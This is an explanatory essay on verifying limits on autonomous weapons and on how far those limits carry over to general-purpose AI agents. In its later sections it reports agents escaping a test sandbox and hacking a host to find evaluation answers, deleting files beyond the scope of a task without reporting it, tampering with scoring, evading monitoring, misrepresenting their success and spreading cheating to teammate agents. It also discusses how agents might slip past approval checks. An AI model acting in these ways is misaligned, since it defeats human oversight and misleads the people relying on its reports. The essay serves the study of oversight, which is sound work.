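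The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", as Altmann notes. But it also wanted the government to look for ways to verify future agreements.

### Sealed records of a human decision

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they happen, assuming a treaty that required a human decision for each one. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want to restrict military robots. Their scheme relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone.

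1. The operator's console records what is on the screen, the operator's commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a computer takes the recording from just before the choice of target up to the order and calculates its hash.
3. A device with a published design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", stores the hash with the exact time. The recording stays with the army.
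4. The console sends this code over the radio link to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time, download the codes and check that the boxes work.
6. If someone later questions the attack, the army hands over the recording. The inspectors calculate its hash again and compare it with the code they already hold.

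Suppose a drone fired a missile at 14:03:21 and the console's code dates from 14:03:19. If the recording matches the code, nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The inspectors also know that the order came before the shot and that the console and the drone were in contact. If the army has no matching recording, or the console's code dates from 14:03:25, the drone may well have fired by itself.

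Altmann suggests that inspectors ask for recordings after a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the army would not have to reveal its tactics during the war. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or respond to suspicions, such as that a drone reacted too fast for a human or that a swarm split into more groups than the army had operators to control.

Random checks of strike recordings would be good at detecting autonomous strikes if they were common, but much less so if they were rare. Ukrainian drones made about 200,000 successful strikes in June 2026. If 1% of those had been autonomous, a random check of 300 recordings would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 20 had been autonomous, inspectors would have needed to check about 28,000 recordings for the same chance.

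### What sealed records could not prove

These figures assume that every attack is on the list. An army could cheat by using drones it had never registered. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons, and Altmann would add witness reports and internet searches to find attacks missing from the records. Near a busy front, where thousands of drones strike every day, investigators would struggle to tell whether a crater came from an unrecorded attack.

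A hash also shows only that nobody changed the recording after the computer sealed it. A program could issue the order while a camera filmed someone resting their hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Software that generates convincing video has made this harder since 2013, although a forger would have to produce the video before the attack or within seconds of it.

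Even an honest recording could show a very poor decision. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Records of such decisions could be in order and still show how brief the review was. Inspectors could check how long operators looked at their targets and what information they had, which no outsider can do now. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Much of the targeting software that armies use today would probably fail that standard.

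Small drones that explode on impact are a problem for the scheme. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, so that the station can store both codes. Small drones would then not need a glass box, but all the evidence would come from the army's console, and nothing on the weapon could confirm it. The rules would also have to define which moment counts as the decision. If a pilot lost the link after locking on to a target, a sealed record of the lock-on would prove that a person chose the target, but nobody could show what the drone did afterwards.

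The most serious gap is that the records cover only past attacks. During a crisis, a government wants to know whether the drones across the border will start attacking by themselves tomorrow, and it cannot learn that from a year of perfect records. Altmann accepts that confirming this in advance is practically impossible. He and Gubrud thought weapons of strategic concern might need stronger measures.

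Sealed records would therefore be better at clearing an honest state than at catching a determined cheat. A falsely accused state could prove its case, and one that refused to produce its recordings would look guilty. Altmann thinks states could start before there is any treaty, by giving the codes to an intermediary both sides trust. The hardware should not be a great obstacle, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

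But the scheme is still only a design. Altmann himself calls for systematic research into how states might cheat, and for tests of the equipment. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, he and Gubrud argued that sealed records, inspections and intelligence together would leave states with little reason to cheat for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". The war in Ukraine has given states more reason to think those benefits are real.

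### Checking rules on large AI models

Researchers have recently studied the related problem of how one country could check what another does with its largest AI models. Unlike a drone's software, these models need buildings full of specialised chips, so inspectors have something physical to start from.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a country declares is what its chips really did, and that there are no undeclared chips doing something else. The researchers describe six largely independent ways to get evidence:

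- security features inside the chips that log what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for instance, how much power a data centre uses;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Suppose a company declares that it spent three months running one approved model on 10,000 chips. Inspectors could repeat samples of the declared work on a small set of secure computers and check whether the results matched. They could then use the power readings to estimate the total work the data centre did. If the declared work made up only 70% of that total, the company would have to account for the rest.

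This could in principle help to verify an autonomy limit on an AI agent that runs in such a data centre. If the software that makes the agent wait for approval ran on the same machines, inspectors could confirm that it was there, but not that anyone read the requests before approving them. Baker and colleagues also warn that a verifiable rule can still fail to address the danger that prompted it.

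Most of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues think that, without much more research, states will probably be able to get around the chip features and external devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also finds that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argues that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. That would require governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret buildings.

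The methods would also miss most weapons, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a strike drone carries its own small computer. The methods could also miss a stolen large model, since the thief might run a few copies of it on far fewer chips.

Whistleblowing and interviews are easier to apply to weapons, and Baker and colleagues consider them the methods that states could use soonest. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender and the attack near Bakhmut came from insiders. But such accounts can be impossible to confirm, and whether anyone reveals a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. A government that removed the approval step from 5,000 drones would need many technicians and commanders to keep quiet, while a single unit that did the same to ten drones would need only a few.

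### Limits that an inspector can see

Some autonomy limits are part of a weapon's construction, which makes them easier to check than a line of code.

| Limit | How someone could check it | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| No onboard computer that can recognise targets | Open a sample of drones and examine the electronics | Fit a guidance module |
| Short flight time | Measure the battery or fuel tank | Fit a larger one, if the drone can carry it |
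| Few munitions | Count the launch tubes or mounting points | Add more, or send more drones |
| AI model available only on the supplier's servers | Monitor requests at the servers | Use another model that runs on the weapon |

Scharre discusses two anti-radar weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy. The HARM's flight time is too short for it to search for hours like the Harpy, and no software update could change that. Inspectors could confirm this from the size of the missile and its motor without seeing any code.

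A ban on onboard targeting computers would be less durable, because guidance modules are small. But to equip 5,000 drones, an army would have to obtain, store and install 5,000 modules. That would take longer than sending out a file, and an intelligence agency might notice the order.

A limit of this kind can make drones less effective. By CSIS's estimates, a Ukrainian unit that gave up autonomous navigation would use about five times as many drones for each hit. An army under heavy jamming is unlikely to accept that just to make inspections easier. Limits on flight time and munitions are more realistic, because many missions need only a short flight and a single warhead.

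### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

A company can also keep a model on its own servers, so that the customer sends requests and never holds a copy. OpenAI chose this arrangement when it agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it supplies its models only through the cloud, does not install them on "edge devices" such as drones, and runs its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Some OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will help oversee the work. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models to direct autonomous weapons.

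Keeping the model only on a remote server is a stronger check than a promise by the customer. A drone that loses its link cannot use the model, even if its commander wants it to. OpenAI can also see the requests sent to the model, which it could not do if it gave the customer a copy.

However, a server could choose targets and send them to a drone over a working satellite link without any person taking part, so OpenAI overstates the obstacle when it says that powering a fully autonomous weapon would require putting the model on the device. To guard against this use, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its staff and its contract. The classifiers would have to distinguish a request to rank targets for an officer from the same request by a program that passes the answer directly to a weapon.

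The contract is narrower than OpenAI's stated principle. OpenAI lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. The contract clause it quotes bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to select and engage targets without further human input, so it is unclear how many uses the clause rules out.

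OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies of early 2026 even if they change later. That could matter a great deal, because President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. But in the published wording, the directive's date appears only in the sentence about testing, and the clause on human control has no date.

The restrictions on suppliers in Trump's June memorandum may also complicate OpenAI's role, because OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety software and can update its classifiers. If a new classifier blocked a kind of request that the Pentagon relied on, OpenAI and the Pentagon could each claim the right to decide whether to allow it.

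None of this amounts to verification for a foreign government, because the requests are secret and the only outside observer is an American company that the Pentagon pays. If OpenAI found a violation, it could end the contract, but it might not be allowed to tell the public why.

### What the treaty drafts offered

The main drafts in the CCW talks did not provide for outside inspectors. The closest to a system of checks was a full text for a Protocol VI to the convention, proposed by Argentina, the Philippines and six other states in July 2022. Under its provisions, summarised in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), states would have reported on their own compliance and met to discuss the reports every year, and dealt with violations by people under their jurisdiction. A state that broke the rules in secret could have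 left that out of its report.

The December 2025 draft contained even less. States would have investigated their own incidents through "effective internal mechanisms", with no duty to share their findings. According to the United Nations transcript, when the Chair presented the final report in September 2026, his list of the subjects it covered ran from the definition of the weapons to accountability and did not include verification. The report also dropped traceability, as Human Rights Watch noted, so states have not even agreed that an attack should leave the kind of record an investigator would need.

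Governments may have left verification out to make agreement easier. Given Türkiye's condition about source code, a demand for inspections could have lost the report a lot of support. But the omission may later make it harder to get a treaty through the US Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Doubts about verification were a major part of the debate when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann adds that opponents of arms control have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext.

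### Treaties that work without inspectors

Supporters of a ban can reply that many rules of war have changed behaviour without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on bullets that expand in the body, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. These bans have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them.

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines provides for somewhat more checking and enforcement. Its members must report on the mines they are destroying and make violations a crime under their own laws, and the treaty includes a procedure for investigating suspected violations. Campaign groups do much of the checking and publish the *Landmine Monitor*. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so a treaty can achieve a lot without a permanent inspectorate.

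Weapons such as mines and expanding bullets are less comparable to autonomous weapons than they first seem, because they leave evidence that ordinary people can find. Deminers dig up mines, and surgeons recognise the wounds from expanding bullets. But a truck destroyed by a drone looks the same whether a pilot or software chose the target, so a campaign group could inspect every crater in a province without learning how many of the attacks had involved a human decision.

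The mine ban has also lost members as mines came to seem more useful. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. They gave six months' public notice, so their neighbours had time to respond, but a country that secretly changed its drones' software would give no notice.

A ban without inspectors could still have some effect inside the armies that accepted it. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. An engineer told to remove the approval step would then know the order was illegal, and a commander would have to hide the change from lawyers, allies and most of the troops. Secrecy makes it harder to train a whole army to use a weapon. But drones with autonomous features need little training, and each step towards autonomy leaves fewer operators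 who might refuse or report a violation.

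## Do limits designed for weapons work for general-purpose AI agents?

A strike drone has only one warhead and limited battery life, even if its owner has secretly removed the approval step. An AI agent that works on computers doesn't have these physical limits, so its owner has to build limits in software. Those limits then have to hold against a system that may be very good with software.

### Comparing a munition with an agent

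The maximum harm from a faulty weapon was the number of systems multiplied by how fast they act, how long people take to stop them and the harm per act. Each of these factors is easier to bound for a munition than for an AI agent.

| What the limit relies on | Munition | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fuel or battery | Any machine that its network connection and passwords open |
| Number of acts | Warheads on board | As many as time and computing power allow |
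| Number of systems | A factory has to build each one | Anyone with the model and enough computing power can start another copy |
| Harm per act | Warhead size gives a first estimate | Anything from none to very large |
| Permitted targets | A list, such as tanks and radars | An instruction in ordinary language |

An agent's reach can also grow with its ability. A drone's fuel limits its range however well it recognizes targets, but an agent that is good at hacking may get into machines that nobody meant it to use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж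 конкуренти*, 2026).

The harm from one act by an AI agent is hard to estimate because the same command can be harmless or disastrous. A delete command might remove a temporary file or a company's only backup. Capping an agent at two deletions therefore does little to limit the damage it can do.

Instructions in ordinary language cause a different problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

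A drone that attacks a tractor has mistaken it for a tank. An AI agent that wrongly deletes a file to free up space may have known exactly what the file was. The deletion did free up space, but the agent misjudged what the people who gave the instruction would have wanted. Testers can show a drone thousands of pictures of each vehicle on its target list, but they cannot try every instruction a user might type, or every situation in which an agent might have to interpret it.

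### How companies restrict their agents

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. It can restrict the agent in four main ways:

- **Permission prompts.** The agent's software pauses before an action and shows the user what the agent is about to do. The user can allow it once, allow all actions of that kind, or refuse.
- **Restricted tools and accounts.** The agent gets its own login, which might let it read invoices but not change a supplier's bank details. Programmers often also run an agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer with little or no access to anything else.
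- **Spending and time caps.** The agent can pay up to a fixed amount or run for a fixed time before it has to stop.
- **Required sign-off.** Some actions need approval from a second person in a separate system. A bank might hold any payment above $10,000 until a manager confirms it.

These measures are fairly similar to the limits in the weapons drafts, with the account in place of the target list and the sandbox in place of the perimeter. Some of them are harder to get around than others. A permission prompt is usually part of the program that runs the agent, often on the same computer. The bank's hold is on the bank's servers, so a confused or disobedient agent would have to break into those servers to remove it.

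A company can also cap the total spending of its AI agents, while armies have no simple equivalent for a fleet of drones. If 100 agents can each spend $500 a day, a shared fault could cost $50,000 a day. Putting them all on one account with a daily limit of $2,000 would cap the loss at $2,000 a day, however many copies someone started.

An agent can do many kinds of serious harm without spending money, though, such as emailing a customer database to the wrong person. A time cap does not help much either, since an agent that acts every five seconds can take 720 actions in an hour. Restricting what the agent can open is probably the most useful measure, and also the one users find most annoying, because an agent without access to the database cannot answer questions about customers.

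### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system with a button or something similar.

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to approve every action. This is close to the American idea of "appropriate" human judgement over weapons. The article is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

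The Act does not apply to military systems, and most agents would not count as high-risk. Article 14 would not normally apply to an agent that writes code for an online shop. It would apply if an employer used the same agent to rank job applicants, because the Act classifies systems by their use.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, companies and their customers mostly decide for themselves how closely to supervise an agent.

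### What users do with permission prompts

The best public evidence on those decisions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the company could follow whole sessions. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

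By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These users did not face combat pressures such as jammed communications or enemy fire, so convenience and growing trust seem to be enough to make many people drop the approval step.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that users are moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

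That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more help. The study does not measure what share of harmful actions users caught, so it cannot show whether watching an agent works as well as approving its actions.

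Among customers' own agents, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the real figures are probably lower, but customers may also have checks later in the process that Anthropic cannot see.

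The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong or ignores its limits, just as a shot limit doesn't protect against faulty targeting software if that software counts its own shots.

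The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, which led Anthropic to think that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

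Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to later Anthropic data covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Someone who starts two sessions every working day will reach 750 sessions in about a year and a half. If the earlier pattern holds, many more people will be using automatic approval by then, even if the models do not improve.

### How much work fits between two checks

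The models have improved a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress with a *time horizon*. It gives an agent many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

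In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A user who gives an agent a 27-hour task and looks only at the result is checking more than three working days of skilled human work at once.

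METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. Suppose an agent is six times faster and takes one action every 10 seconds. It would need 4.5 hours and 1,620 actions to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours. A person who spent 10 seconds approving each action would spend 4.5 hours on approvals and learn very little about any of the actions.

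Checking only the result is quicker but harder to do well. By definition, the agent fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon. METR can easily find the failures when it can score the answers automatically, but a manager who has asked for a new payment system may have to read much of the code or trust the agent's own account of it.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, so people may have to step in more often than a 27-hour horizon suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. The figures for OpenAI come from its *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents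 ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

An agent doing ordinary office work, then, may realistically do what would take a person a few hours between checks. That is still hundreds of actions, and the gap is growing. The EU has delayed most of its oversight duties by 16 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold in that time.

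### Whether agents stay within their instructions

Having fewer checks on agents would matter less if they reliably did only what their users had authorised. OpenAI tests for this, and in September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and whether it reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model would go beyond the original request without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

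OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in computer use, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can be more capable than its predecessor yet worse at keeping to its limits. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public could use the model, as a review should. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results, much as the Pentagon does with its own weapons.

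Outside tests show how much models differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The table's last column shows the chance that an agent would cheat at least once in 20 runs, assuming the runs are independent.

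| Model | Runs with cheating | At least once in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99% |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer can apparently make a highly capable model that rarely cheats in such tests. Because models differ, permission settings that are reasonable for one could be reckless for another. A company that switches to a cheaper model without reviewing its agents' permissions may be taking a much bigger risk than it realises.

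Rates may differ in everyday use, because a test scenario can give an agent more opportunity to cheat than most real tasks do. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some of these cases involved unauthorised actions. Each figure represents about 170 sessions, which is a lot if the agents are working on software that other people depend on. A British safety evaluation in August also found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

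Agents that work together may not fail independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

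Vaid's agents could pick up new faults from one another during the job, even if they rarely cheated alone. These would add to any faults they shared from the start, as identical drones do. A limit for a team of agents therefore has to cover what they can show each other, and a reviewer who rejects bad work may also need to remove it from the shared record.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

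Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that developers should rule out the highest level of autonomy. They describe a scale on which each higher level takes some control away from people. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At intermediate levels, the model chooses which tools to use and how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints.

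Mitchell and her colleagues examine values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and find that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Some benefits grow too, but they think these don't justify the top level of autonomy. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People found the error by checking other warning systems. With a fully autonomous system, there might have been nobody to make that check.

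The main reply is that companies can keep most of the benefit at an acceptable risk by adjusting autonomy to the task and monitoring the agent. Anthropic takes this position in advising governments not to require human approval for every action. It expects such a rule to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but the work of approving 1,620 actions one by one supports its objection.

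Anthropic's data also show that autonomous work is often harmless. Claude rated samples of tool calls for autonomy and risk on a scale of 1 to 10. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule based on autonomy alone would restrict the system checks more tightly than access to the medical records.

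These scores compare different tasks, though, so they do not refute Mitchell and her colleagues' claim, which is that risk grows as an agent gets more freedom in the same task. An agent that retrieves medical records for anyone who asks is presumably riskier than one that waits for a nurse.

The two sides are closer in practice about which actions need human approval. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the agent with 1,620 actions, about 13 would need approval. A person could spend five minutes on each and finish in just over an hour. That would be far better supervision than clicking to approve all 1,620, and a human would still control the irreversible steps.

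The difficulty is recognising those 13 actions. If the agent has to identify them, a deceptive or mistaken agent can let one through. It is safer for the email server or the bank to hold certain actions automatically, whatever the agent calls them. Some harm also comes from a series of reversible steps, as when an agent's small changes to a program over several hours together create a security flaw.

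Graded autonomy is the better policy for most of what agents do today, provided that something outside the agent enforces the grades. The argument for a ban is stronger for agents that could copy themselves to other computers or change their own permissions, because people could no longer lower such an agent's grade if they had set it too high.

### A British proposal on human control

In a speech on 30 November 2026, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

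The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that wording on human control will be easy to agree on but hard to apply. Türkiye accepted a text on human judgement while denying that it required constant human control. A government could likewise sign a compact on AI and consider a user with automatic approval and a stop button to be in control. To rule that out, the compact would have to name actions that always require a person's approval, such as changing an agent's own permissions. Disclosure and independent checks could achieve more than a general promise of human control, because the September report on weapons did not provide for outside inspectors.

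### Lessons that carry over from weapons

Limits on agents need independent enforcement even more than limits on weapons do, and human approval of an agent's actions depends on the same conditions as human approval of a weapon's targets.

The ICRC recommends confining autonomous weapons to objects such as tanks and radars because their legal status rarely changes while a weapon is searching. A company can also usefully apply similar reasoning to an AI agent by letting it work on a copy of the company's database, where mistakes do not affect any customer, and having a person approve the changes before they go into the real one.

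Limits on a weapon's area and duration of operation work poorly for general-purpose AI agents, because ten minutes on one server can be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the server does and who else relies on it. Testing against a fixed list of targets is also of little use, because an agent has no such list.

### Where agents are easier to limit

Agents are easier to monitor than weapons in some ways. A computer can record every command an agent runs, when it ran it and whether anyone approved it. If the record is kept on a separate machine that the agent cannot write to, investigators can review the whole sequence afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann had to design special hardware to get a much less complete record from a drone.

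Someone still has to read the logs, and in practice other AI systems would do most of the reading, because one agent on a 27-hour task might produce 1,620 entries and a company may run thousands of agents. Zhang's study used automated tools to find rare cases in thousands of sessions, which suggests this can work. Vaid's results are a reason to keep the monitors from learning bad behavior from the agents they watch.

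An auditor can also inspect part of an agent without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a method for scoring autonomy from the orchestration code, the program that connects a model to its tools and controls when the model has to stop. An auditor could use such a method to check whether an agent has an approval step, without risking damage by the agent during the test. As with a drone, the owner could change the code after the inspection.

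Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can cut off a dangerous customer or withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. A company can also cancel an agent's password in seconds, whereas nobody can call off a Harpy drone after launch. Cancelling the password stops most of what a faulty agent can do, but it doesn't recall a sent email or restore a deleted backup, and an agent with several accounts may still have another way in.

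This advantage disappears when people download an open model and run it themselves, because the developer cannot see what the copies do or switch them off. According to InternetUA, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers in Gray Swan's cheating test.
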